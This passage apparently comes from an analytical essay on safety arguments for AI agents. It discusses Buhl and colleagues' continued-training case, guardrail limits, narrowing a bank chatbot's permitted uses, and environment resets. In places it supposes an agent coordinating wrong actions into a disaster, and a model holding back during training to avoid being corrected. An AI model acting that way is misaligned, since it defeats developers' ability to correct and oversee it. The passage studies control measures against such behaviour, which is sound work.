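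The third and fourth parts of the argument therefore both fail when a single act can be catastrophic, because a later update cannot undo the act and even a tiny error rate is too high. Buhl and colleagues write that a high-stakes setting would need a separate guarantee that the model would also behave well when training could not correct it.

Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent would coordinate its errors, so even small ones might add up to a disaster. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are wrong, it makes about ten errors. The setting can tolerate this error rate if serious harm requires at least 50 coordinated wrong actions. To prevent wrong actions from accumulating, the developers keep the agent in a data centre with no outside connection and reset the data centre after each run of, for example, 12 hours.

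Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. No method can show that a model has not held back during training to avoid having certain behaviour corrected. The human judgements behind the debates may also contain systematic mistakes, which continued training would reinforce. Finally, the setting has to be what the developers think it is, which was not the case in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

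A general-purpose model gets both low-stakes and high-stakes requests. Continued training may be enough for film recommendations but not for drug doses, so an operator has to separate the two kinds of request before using the argument.

### Narrowing the permitted uses

Buhl and colleagues do this by restricting what the agent may work on. It answers questions about AI research that do not depend on value judgements, and it has no outside connection. A bank could restrict its chatbot to choosing among 200 approved replies to common questions and pass everything else to staff. The bank would then have a finite list of answers and a record of similar past questions, and the calibrate-then-monitor argument works best under these conditions.

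A restriction helps only if the operator can enforce it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. For example, a simple program can exactly enforce "Send only replies from this list", but no program can exactly enforce "Never write a program that would eventually delete a customer's file", because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would delete the file. A guard that blocked all such programs would also have to block infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem does not show how often a practical filter makes mistakes, but it is a reason to prefer rules about the form of an output over rules about its effects.

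An approved reply may still answer the wrong question, so the bank also has to keep unsuitable questions out, and letting even a few through can raise the failure rate considerably. Suppose 60% of questions are within the permitted topics, where the chatbot's failure rate is at most 0.1%. A filter passes all the permitted questions and 2% of the off-topic ones, and the chatbot fails on half of the off-topic questions that get through. About 1.3% of the questions it answers are then off-topic, which raises the upper limit on its overall failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.76%. Because the filter's mistakes cause most of the failures, the bank should calibrate on everything the filter lets through, not only on permitted questions.

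Narrow use also lets an operator notice some conditional shifts without statistics. A bank that permits questions about its own fees knows when it changes those fees, so it can withdraw the old replies and the old failure bound the same day. The developer of a general-purpose model has no list of such changes, because the right answers to its users' questions depend on laws, prices, software and much else that other people change.

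The operator can also restrict an agent's environment. If the bank's coding agent starts every task from the same copy of the repository, its earlier edits cannot affect later tasks. With a fixed mix of requests, whole trajectories could then be independent draws from one distribution, as E-valuator requires. But the agent's work no longer accumulates, so a developer has to review each change and merge it into the real code. The bank also needs new calibration data each time it updates the agent's starting copy.

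The main loss is generality. A chatbot with 200 replies cannot help a customer whose problem nobody foresaw, and handling such problems is a large part of why the bank would want a language model. The bank can widen the permitted uses gradually. It can sample the questions it has turned away, grade the chatbot's trial answers, and certify a new topic when the results are good enough. Each topic needs its own graded outputs, as with the separate certificates of Priye and colleagues. A loose limit on errors requires hundreds of these outputs, and a strict one requires thousands. Staff have to answer the questions until that grading is finished.
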